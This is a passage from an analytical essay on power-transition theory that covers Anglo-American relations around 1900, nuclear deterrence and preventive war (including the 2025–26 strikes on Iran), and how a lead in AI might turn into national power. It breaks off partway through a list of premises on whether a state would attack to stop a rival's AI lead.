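In 1895 the United States intervened in a dispute over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. Its secretary of state, Richard Olney, told Britain that his country was "practically sovereign on this continent". The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, rejected the claim. In December President Grover Cleveland asked Congress for a commission to determine the border and implied that he would go to war to enforce the result. Within a month the British cabinet decided to seek a settlement, and the dispute went to arbitration. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border voted with the Americans against the Canadians.

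Kori Schake's *Safe Passage* (2017) attributes this peaceful outcome to shared values and a growing regard between two liberal democracies. Some British politicians expressed such feelings. Arthur Balfour, a cabinet member, said in January 1896 that war with the United States would have some of the horror of a civil war. But Ross objects that Schake cites no British archives, or histories based on them, to show that these feelings decided policy. The two countries already shared a language and much of their political culture when they fought in 1812, and when they nearly fought in 1861 after the American navy seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship. Schake's defenders can reply that Britain became more democratic after 1867. Salisbury, however, wrote privately in 1902 that Britain could have reduced American power to manageable proportions by intervening in the American Civil War.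 He regretted missing this chance for something like a preventive war, so affection can hardly have restrained him.

A second explanation is that Britain had more pressing rivals. Less than three weeks after Cleveland's message, the German Kaiser publicly congratulated the Boer leader Paul Kruger on defeating a raid from British territory in southern Africa. France and Russia were competing with Britain in Africa and Asia. Britain conceded the canal during the Boer War. It also allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Neither Japan nor Russia was a liberal democracy, so shared values can't explain the whole pattern.

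The third explanation is distance. The disputes took place near the United States and far from Britain, and they threatened no vital British interest. Ross questions whether this was a power transition of the dangerous kind, since the great transition wars were fought in the powers' own regions. But distance alone did not make Britain give way. In 1898 it was ready to fight France over Fashoda, a remote fort on the upper Nile, even though France was also a democracy. Britain had the stronger navy and a much larger force nearby, and France withdrew.

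The comparison suggests that distance mattered mostly because it affected local strength. Britain could have sent a larger fleet to the Americas, but only by leaving itself exposed to rivals closer to home. Distance and other threats together explain the concessions better than culture does, though shared values probably made the concessions easier to defend in Parliament.

### Leaders who put off the problem

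David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) adds time horizons to this account to explain why declining states so often trade and cooperate with the states overtaking them. A government can act against a rising state now, while it is easy to do so, or wait until it knows more about what that state wants. It cannot assign reliable probabilities to what another country will want in twenty years, whereas cooperation brings immediate benefits. Leaders with urgent problems therefore tend to wait, which suits a rising state that expects its position to improve with time.

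This kind of cooperation can last for decades. It breaks down when leaders of the declining state begin to worry more about the distant future, perhaps because a nearer threat has faded or the rising state has done something alarming. In the bargaining model, too, a declining government that cares more about the future is easier to provoke.

On this view, other threats helped to keep the peace between Britain and the United States partly by keeping British leaders busy. But a government's time horizon is hard to measure in advance. If researchers infer it from the government's willingness to cooperate, the argument is circular, as are some accounts of dissatisfaction.

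Goddard's own book, *When Right Makes Might* (2018), gives more weight to what rising states say. It argues that Britain tolerated American expansion around 1820 because President James Monroe justified it in terms of law and free trade. Ross asks why the British believed him when American leaders used expansionist language at home. He answers that Britain was in a recession, faced widespread protests, and had its own reasons to buy time. If he is right, reassuring words work best on leaders who already want to postpone a confrontation.

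### When only two great powers remain

If there are only two great powers, neither needs the other against a third, so a declining one has little strategic value to its rival. In Shifrinson's theory, the rising state then has only the two predatory strategies to choose from. The declining state's armed forces can slow the predation, but good behaviour will not stop it. In the roundtable, William Wohlforth draws the blunt conclusion that a rising state should weaken even a cooperative rival if it does not need that rival's help and the rival cannot resist.

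Retrenchment is therefore riskier in a two-power world, because cuts to the armed forces invite relegation, and it is also less likely. Ross reports MacDonald and Parent's finding that states retrench more readily when an ally can take over some of their burdens, and less readily when they are used to being first. In *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, MacDonald and Parent (2024) think the United States can safely pull back from that region because capable local states could take its place. Ross sees no such state in East Asia, where he counts only the United States and China as great powers. He expects the United States to resist retrenchment, and China to pursue a weakening strategy while American naval and air forces remain strong.

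The result depends on who counts as a great power. In an early profile by MIT News, Shifrinson described Asia as a region of several powers, including India, Japan and Russia. He advised a declining United States to pull back, since holding on would encourage allies to leave the work to the Americans. The rise of a new power can also make a declining state valuable again. Wohlforth asks when China's rise made Russia worth courting, which cannot be determined from the theory.

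A declining state in a two-power world will find a promise of gentle treatment hard to believe, because the stronger state will not need its help later. This severe commitment problem strengthens the motive for preventive war. Taliaferro offers the stronger state a reason for restraint. He says that relegation worked in 1990 but could not guarantee that Russia would stay weak, and that Russian resentment of how the Cold War ended has done harm since. Larson adds that respect and a share in leadership would demand less of the stronger state than propping up a declining state's power. But the benefits of restraint come late, and the opportunity to weaken a rival may not last. In Shifrinson's account, the United States went from caution to relegation less than three months after the Berlin Wall opened.

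## Nuclear deterrence as a brake on transition wars

Theorists of nuclear deterrence think a state with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, has less reason to fight a faster-growing rival while it still can, because it can lose influence to the rival without risking conquest. In 1990, for example, the Soviet Union lost its position in central Europe despite its huge nuclear arsenal, but it had no reason to fear an invasion.

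### Why being overtaken should matter less

Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's armed forces before it could destroy its cities. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing the war. Jervis argues in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* that once both sides have second-strike forces, military superiority no longer guarantees a decisive victory, and the fear of devastation makes deterrence fairly easy.

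In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz calls nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". He thinks even weak and poor states can easily build a small force that will survive an attack, according to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of his work in The National Interest. If no state can be confident of disarming another, he writes, "force comparisons are irrelevant".

If Waltz and Jervis are right, Organski's argument fails for nuclear rivals because nearing parity does not give a challenger a real chance of winning. The declining leader in Gilpin's theory would also lose the military advantage that made a preventive war attractive.

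Their argument is most convincing when a state's survival is at stake. As Walt summarises it in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, a second-strike force lets a state protect its sovereignty by threatening an aggressor with losses greater than its gains. The same threat is harder to believe in defence of a distant ally or a few uninhabited islands, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Two nuclear powers can still quarrel seriously over who leads the international order.

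The record of nuclear crises gives Waltz and Jervis some support. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reported that states with larger arsenals than their opponents tend to win crises. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, find too little evidence that superiority has an effect, but they find that states with an assured second-strike force won more often. They warn that there have been too few nuclear crises to draw strong conclusions.

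### The worked example with a higher cost of war

In the earlier example of a sudden power shift, the declining state attacked because its chance of winning a war was about to fall from 0.6 to 0.3. It valued next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's and would lose one year's worth of the disputed benefits by fighting.

If war costs c, an attack is worth 0.6/0.1 − c, or 6 − c, to the declining state. If that state waits, the rising state can give it all of this year's benefit, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore still worth 1 even if the declining state gets nothing in any later year. An attack is also worth 1 when c is 5, and at any higher cost it is worth less than peace. The size and speed of the shift then no longer matter, because the calculation already assumes that the declining state ends up with nothing. By the same arithmetic, a cost of 9 would restrain even a state that was certain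 to win.

This result holds only if the worst peace is worth at least zero. A government that expected conquest or massacre might value defeat without a fight at −10. Waiting could then be worth as little as 1 − 0.9 × 10, or −8, and the losses from war would have to reach 14 to ensure that no shift could make attacking better than waiting. A second-strike force helps here too, because a state that can retaliate has less reason to expect conquest or massacre.

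In almost any dispute, losing several large cities would be far worse than losing five years of the benefits at stake. But an attacker also considers how likely that loss is. Suppose that, measured in years of those benefits, conventional fighting would bring a loss of 1 and nuclear retaliation would add 100. The expected loss reaches 5 when the chance of retaliation is 4 percent. Deterrence can therefore work even if retaliation is unlikely, but below 4 percent the original motive for attack returns. A leader might put the risk that low because he expects the war to stay conventional or expects to destroy the rival's weapons first.

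### Wars that stay conventional

According to the "stability-instability paradox", an idea that the political scientist Glenn Snyder developed in the 1960s, two sides have less reason to avoid a conventional war if both are sure that neither will start a nuclear one. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) formalizes this idea in a model where an incentive for either side to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the probability of conventional war. Making nuclear forces safer from attack could therefore make conventional war more likely.

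Jervis did not think limited war was a great danger in practice, because a state that started one could not be sure of keeping it limited. Schram, in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models this kind of accidental escalation and finds that deterrence may require larger conventional forces once this risk is included. On this view, the conventional balance still matters between states with nuclear weapons.

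Robert Powell's 2015 model explains how a weaker state could exploit the risk of a nuclear exchange. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, describe a challenger choosing how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chances if the war stays limited, but also raises that risk. The same trade-off discourages a stronger defender from using all its force. A weak state that cares more about the issue can therefore make the outcome depend more on resolve than on strength.

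Powell's example is the Kargil war of 1999, fought a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani forces occupied positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and India drove them out without crossing the line. Powell thinks the risk of escalation deterred India from a larger attack. But as Bailo and Goldsmith point out, specialists disagree about India's motives. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief, who said that India held back to win international support. Sumit Ganguly infers that Pakistan's arsenal was the main reason, though he concedes that no statement by Indian officials proves it.

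Nuclear rivals can also fight through others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) find that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly, and argue that earlier studies got mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war fall steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars are more likely when only one does. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives the counts from his data, where each observation is a pair of states in one year.

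| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Both states have nuclear weapons | 0 | 805 |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the evidence from 1945 to 2000 in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) and found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. Earlier work had implied that they were about 2.7 million times less likely. Bell and Miller (2013) attribute an overestimate of that order to a computational error in a 2009 study.

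Such errors are easy to make because the table contains a zero. Standard statistical methods cannot produce a finite estimate of the effect of nuclear weapons, because the fit keeps improving as the estimated effect gets larger. In the simplest case, a common correction amounts to adding half an observation to each cell, which Beiser-McGrath shows can reverse the result. With the correction, the war rate for nuclear pairs becomes 0.5/806, about four and a half times the rate for other pairs, although no nuclear pair fought a war. Bell and Miller used a correction of this type, which may have contributed to their finding.

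The raw numbers are also weak evidence. At the war rate of the other pairs, the nuclear pairs would be expected to have only about 0.1 wars in 805 observations, so there would be a 90 percent chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons had no effect. But most of the other pairs had little reason or ability to fight each other, and the nuclear pairs include some bitter rivals. If the nuclear pairs would have fought thirty times as often as the rest without the weapons, the expected number would be 3.3 wars, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 4 percent. Nobody can observe what that risk would have been. Kargil, which killed more than 1,000 people by some counts, is not listed as a war in the table. Including it would give the nuclear pairs a war rate nine times that of the others.

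The studies also disagree about smaller conflicts. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* supports the paradox, finding that nuclear states take more risks in lower-intensity disputes. Bell and Miller find little sign of this after accounting for how often each pair of states fought before acquiring nuclear weapons. They do find more low-level conflict when only one state is nuclear, which they think happens because nuclear states expand their interests and quarrel with new opponents.

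Bailo and Goldsmith object that both studies compare nuclear rivals with pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey. They instead compare each nuclear rivalry with a weighted mix of non-nuclear pairs that had a similar history of conflict. For India and Pakistan, the mix is mostly Egypt–Israel (57 percent) and Greece–Turkey (32 percent). Conflict between India and Pakistan rose well above the level in this mix after 1990, the year they count Pakistan as a nuclear power. They found no such rise for China and India after 1988, or for North Korea and the United States after 2006, though they had only four years of data for the last pair. The India–Pakistan result is also uncertain, because an insurgency in Kashmir began at about the same time.

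Together, these studies do not show how much nuclear weapons reduce the risk of a war between great powers. The case for a large effect depends mainly on the size of the losses leaders would face and on the absence of any such war since 1945.

### Can an attacker find and destroy the weapons?

The other way to escape retaliation is a disarming first strike. In the 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that stable deterrence would take sustained effort and would not follow automatically from both sides having nuclear weapons. Bombers on a few known airfields, for example, might not survive to retaliate.

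Keir Lieber and Daryl Press revived this concern. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that states have protected their weapons mainly by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, and by hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers. They argue that better accuracy undermines hardening and better sensors undermine hiding. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 percent chance by 2017.

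If an attacker aimed two of the 2017 warheads at each of 100 silos, about four silos would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be under 2 percent. Five warheads per silo would raise that chance to about 97 percent, just above the 96 percent that the attacker needed in the worked example. These figures assume that the warheads fail independently. The defender could also launch its missiles before the attacking warheads arrived. Submarines at sea are much harder to find than silos, though some writers expect AI to help with the search.

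Lieber and Press can cite the nuclear powers' behavior during the Cold War as evidence for their view. If a small survivable force was enough, the United States and the Soviet Union wasted enormous sums on weapons designed to destroy each other's weapons. Jervis thought they did waste the money, because their leaders failed to understand what nuclear weapons had changed. Both accounts fit the arms race, but they differ over whether a state's lead in finding and destroying weapons could ever be large enough to use. No state has tried to use such a lead.

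A rival can respond by building more launchers, as China has been doing. The legal limits on American and Russian arsenals have also ended. Lowther and Cimbala note that New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries, expired in February 2026. A state can therefore lose its second-strike force, or fear that it will, even after decades of stable deterrence, and that fear would restore the motive for preventive war.

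### Kugler and Zagare on nuclear parity

Power transition theorists have a more basic objection. In *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, Kugler and Zagare (1990) assume that leaders still decide whether to go to war by weighing its gains and losses against those of the alternatives, however destructive the weapons are. They define nuclear parity as mutual assured destruction, the condition that Waltz and Jervis consider safest, and conclude that it is unstable if the challenger is dissatisfied and willing to take risks.

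In their model each state can challenge the status quo or leave it alone. At parity, each ranks the possible outcomes in the same order:

1. it challenges and the other gives way
2. the status quo continues
3. both fight
4. it gives way to the other's challenge

If both leaders see this clearly, neither issues a challenge, since the other would resist and both prefer the status quo to a war. But Kugler and Zagare assume that a risk-taking leader overestimates his own strength. He believes the other side would give way rather than fight, so he challenges it. If the opponent is cautious, it gives way; otherwise there is a war.

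The weak point in Kugler and Zagare's argument is the assumption that at parity each state would rather fight than give way. This is plausible for a conventional war, but Waltz and Jervis would reply that when fighting means losing most of one's cities, giving way is better on almost any issue short of survival. A state with that preference might still challenge a rival, but its leader would have to be extremely confident that the rival would back down. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how leaders compare a humiliating defeat with a nuclear war, which a formal model cannot settle.

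Kugler and Zagare argue that the United States had nuclear superiority until about 1974 and was satisfied with the international order, so their theory predicts peace for those years even without mutual deterrence. The Soviet Union collapsed soon after their article appeared, without ever overtaking the United States. The Cold War was therefore a poor test of what happens when a dissatisfied nuclear power passes the leader.

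They also ask why the Soviet Union did not attack China in the 1960s, when China could barely retaliate. They say deterrence theory can attribute this only to luck. But their own explanation has a gap, because they predict peace when one side is far stronger and satisfied, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting over their border.

### The dangerous period before a state can retaliate

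A second-strike force may deter a preventive war once a state has it, but acquiring one is a large and often rapid power shift. Enemies that attack before the weapons are ready risk roughly the losses of a conventional war, but if they attack later, they could lose their cities. In Debs and Monteiro's account, the United States feared this kind of shift from Iraq.

*Unfair fights*, a study of emerging nuclear capability based on bargaining models, concludes that the risk of war should be greatest when the existing nuclear power or regional leader is much stronger than the newcomer, and that shifts near parity are not especially dangerous. In *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises, while the opponents of states that already had the weapons were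 more reluctant to use violence.

The United States had such an opportunity against the Soviet Union after the first Soviet test in August 1949. In 1950 it had around 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. Days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb facilities in a week. An internal policy paper that year, NSC 68, rejected preventive war on the grounds that a nuclear attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Eisenhower also considered preventive war, but his administration formally rejected it at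 the end of 1954.

China's nuclear programme again raised the question of a preventive attack. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. In 1969, during the Sino-Soviet border fighting, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed Chinese nuclear sites. The response was discouraging, and Soviet leaders also had to consider the risk of a long land war against a country with several times their population.

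Decisions like these are easy to miss in a list of wars, so Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They explain on the political science site Good Authority that the strikes include wartime attacks, such as those on Germany in the Second World War and on Iraq in 1991, and sudden peacetime attacks, such as Israel's on the Iraqi reactor in 1981. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted the facilities or materials of a country without nuclear weapons.

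Fuhrmann and Kreps find that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attacks on nuclear programs. States are more likely to strike, or consider it, when they expect the other government to use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. Past violent conflict, a highly autocratic opponent and divergent foreign policies all strengthen this fear. The finding about retaliation does not contradict Waltz, because it concerns countries that did not yet have a nuclear deterrent. But it means that a state cannot count on its conventional forces to protect it while it builds one.

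### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran met all three conditions. It had an autocratic government, it opposed Israel and the United States in foreign policy, and it had exchanged direct strikes with Israel in 2024. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists on 13 June. On 22 June the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire took effect two days later.

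Israel described its attack as preemptive, but the available evidence fits a preventive attack better. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The Israeli government disputed how much time was left, but it mainly feared what Iran could do once it had a nuclear weapon.

The bombing badly damaged the enrichment plants but did not end the dispute. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could then no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. A Belfer Center policy brief on earlier attacks had warned that strikes can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

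On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much larger campaign that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. The war's aims went well beyond the nuclear programme, so it was not purely preventive. Still, the return to war within nine months supports Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection that fighting may leave a commitment problem unsolved, especially if it only delays a rival.

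Other governments may conclude from North Korea's experience that they should finish a weapon quickly and in secret. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 but did not, and North Korea has since tested six nuclear devices without being attacked. But North Korea had not yet tested a bomb in 1994, and a major reason for American restraint was that North Korean artillery could already hit Seoul.

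## How a lead in AI could become a lead in power

Unlike a nuclear bomb, whose military effect is obvious, a lead in AI would have to pass through several steps before it changed the balance between states. Better models would have to speed up AI research, or at least keep the leader ahead, and then improve wider science and industry. The armed forces would have to buy the results and learn to use them, and other governments would have to start treating the leader differently. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, concede that AI has not yet transformed the foundations of national power. They think either the models are still too weak or people have not found the right way to use them.

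### What a six-month lag means

Analysts often express a rival's lag in months, but how much the lag matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose an index of model performance doubles every T months, and the rival reaches each level six months after the leader. The leader's score is then 2^(6/T) times the rival's.

| Doubling time | Leader's score divided by the rival's |
|---|---|
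| 7 months | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 64 |

The two slower rates are close to measured ones, but nobody has measured a doubling every month. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that the best models can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

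If a leader and its rival both double their AI capability every seven months, a six-month lead keeps the leader about 1.8 times as capable. The ratio grows if the leader speeds up. If the leader's doubling time drops to one month, the rival still needs six months to reach the level at which the leader began to accelerate, and by then the leader has doubled its capability six more times. The leader is then 64 times as capable as the rival, although the rival was never more than six months behind.

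The size of a lead in AI depends on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have averaged 8 points below the best closed ones. Top models score 150 or more, so the gap is about 5 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which each point multiplies capability by about 2.7, which makes the same gap a factor of nearly 3,000. The paper also cites estimates of how much computing power a better model can substitute for. By those estimates, which are out of date, an 8-point lead is worth as much as having 3 to 11 times the computing power for running AI researchers. None of these figures measures a country's power, such as how many more ships or missiles it could build.

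### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimate how many months Chinese AI models are behind American ones. Stanford University's AI Index, summarised by Caixin Global (2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence, reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), compare test scores instead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a newer estimate in months, from late 2026.

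| Estimate | Date | How far Chinese models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford, via Caixin Global | April 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, via The Business Times | October 2026 | 3 percent |
| Tom's Hardware | Late 2026 | Up to 9 months, if new restrictions bite |

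Bloomberg Intelligence found the smallest gap on record between the best American and Chinese models, down from 15 percent earlier in 2026, while Tom's Hardware expects the gap to widen. Part of the explanation is that scores bunch together near the top of a test. On LiveBench, which Bloomberg Intelligence used, DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, a difference of about 3 percent. If the maximum is 100, however, the Chinese model lost about 14 percent more marks than the American one. The size of the gap also depends on the test. Tom's Hardware reports 65 points for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on an index that covers a wide range of benchmarks.

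A lead measured in months is easier to interpret, but it jumps whenever either side releases a model, which helps to explain Epoch AI's wide range. These comparisons cover only released models, so they leave out those that developers are still testing. With those reservations, the evidence suggests an American lead of roughly six to nine months in general-purpose models.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China is limited most by its supply of advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use that electricity for AI without chips. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, one Nvidia Rubin chip can do as much work running models as 25 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips. Cheap power lowers the cost of running less efficient chips, but Chinese factories would still have to make 25 of them to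 match each Rubin chip. Qian also finds little sign that Chinese researchers are leaving America. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Imitation narrows the gap. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, which costs less than developing the ability to produce them independently. Several Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation, and American companies are trying to block it. Theft could narrow the gap further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites writers who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would immediately have an equally capable model, but would still need the chips to run it across an economy.

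### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months matters far more if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them machines. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if development continues unchecked.

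Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper is dated September 2026, show that even full automation of AI research need not lead to an explosion. They ask when progress would accelerate without any further growth in people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when models improve
- how much models improve when algorithms do

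Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product is above 1. Below 1, growth slows unless people and chips keep increasing.

On their rough calibration, one more point on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by 15 percent to reach that threshold. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so the product is about 9/15, or 0.6. That is well short of an explosion, but the same equations imply that if the product stayed at 0.6, algorithms would eventually improve 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as they would with the same growth in people and chips but no help from AI. The effect of each point also seems to be rising. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists had called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

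Shortages of computing power, good data or human judgement could limit how much AI researchers produce. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If every idea needs an experiment, a laboratory with ten times as many AI researchers may just have a longer queue for its chips.

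AI developers' own figures show a steep rise in the use of AI. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An OpenAI chart, which Willison (2026) reproduced, shows the median researcher's daily use of coding agents growing from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. But lines of code and spending measure activity, and people's estimates of their own productivity have risen less, by 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about 4 times in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model.

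Direct tests are less impressive. In a METR experiment described by The Decoder, six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that people had already made many times faster. They contributed only a little, though stronger models have come out since. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest goes quickly at first and then slows to the pace of the human pickers. A burst of easy improvements is therefore weak evidence that AI research will stay faster.

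### From the laboratory to industry and the armed forces

AI could become very good at improving AI without getting much better at other valuable work, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. Scores on AI research benchmarks would rise quickly while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

To illustrate a broader acceleration, Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate, and navies might be able to find the submarines that several nuclear powers rely on to retaliate. The last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed. But the example assumes that AI will greatly speed up science, which is the step most in doubt. Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science,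 and they quote two critics, Kapoor and Narayanan, who fear it could slow science down by getting good predictions out of wrong theories. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks nuclear powers could protect their forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

New weapons also have to get through procurement and production. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. In his view, an unprepared military could have plenty of AI available and still be unable to use it.

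Cyber operations avoid most of these delays, because new software doesn't need a shipyard. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, performed significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. But its developer planned to publish the weights within days. Once weights are public, any government or criminal group with enough chips can run the model, and nobody can recall it. The leader may keep an advantage in cyber operations while its older capabilities spread to others.

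### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the lasting gains from a general-purpose technology go to the country that spreads it through its whole economy, which takes a large supply of ordinary engineers. He doubts that great powers rise by inventing the most important technologies first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead because its industries adopted machine-based manufacturing more widely. According to Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Ding applies this argument to AI by describing a sprint to invent advanced systems followed by a marathon to adopt them.

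A country that starts late can make up for it by adopting AI more widely, but this becomes harder the faster AI progresses. Suppose that AI's benefit to a country is the quality of its models multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them, and that the leader uses AI in 10 percent of its economy. If the leader's models are 1.8 times as good as the rival's, the rival draws level by using AI in 18 percent of its own economy. If they are 2.8 times as good, it needs 28 percent. If they are 64 times as good, it would need 640 percent, which is impossible. This formula overstates the leader's advantage, because a model that is 64 times as good will not make a building site work 64 times as fast.

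Ding's argument is strong at the rates of progress measured so far, and a country could overcome a lag of six to nine months by using AI more widely. The argument would fail if progress became extremely fast and most valuable work needed few physical inputs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes a similar division between people who see AI as a "normal technology", comparable to steam or electricity, and those who expect it to become an autonomous power.

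Ding's argument is also about economic strength, but a single invention can change the military balance without spreading, as the atomic bomb did in 1945, when the United States had only a few. If AI led to a comparable weapon, being first could matter even if the wider economy had hardly changed.

Jackson adds that accidents and misuse will cancel some of AI's benefits. If the leader gains 100 a year from AI but loses 40 to them, a slower rival that gains 80 and loses 10 has the larger net gain, 70 to 60.

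### What rivals can see

A state gains political influence from AI if other states depend on its chips and models, or if they fear what it could do with them. Substitutes weaken that dependence. Before the First World War, German chemists found a way to make explosives without imported saltpetre, and free Chinese models may now give other countries an alternative to American ones. How much other states fear it depends on what they believe about its lead, which they can't easily check.

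American satellites settled the question of the missile gap by photographing launchers, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. A satellite can find a data centre and its power lines, but it can't show which programs are running inside. Pruet and colleagues think a rival might be unable to detect an important discovery made in a small data centre. British intelligence set a precedent when it discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before others published it.

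Testing a model doesn't settle the matter either, because many tasks it fails with a little computing become possible when it has more time to reason. A tester with a small budget will therefore underestimate the model. Even well-placed outsiders lack basic facts. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing the laboratories spend on running AI researchers, although that number is central to estimating whether progress will accelerate.

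Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking each country's "National Inference Compute" (the rate at which it can produce useful output from models of a given quality) and how quickly its government could redirect that computing in an emergency. This would help, but like CINC, it counts resources and leaves out how well a state uses them.

Without an agreed count, officials may rely on impressions. Qian finds that many people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win, even though Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year. Several told Qian that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough.

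## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AI lead

A government that is falling behind in AI has to decide how large a lead it can tolerate, and whether to attack before its rival's lead grows too large. The case for expecting an attack has five premises:

1. The rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep that position.
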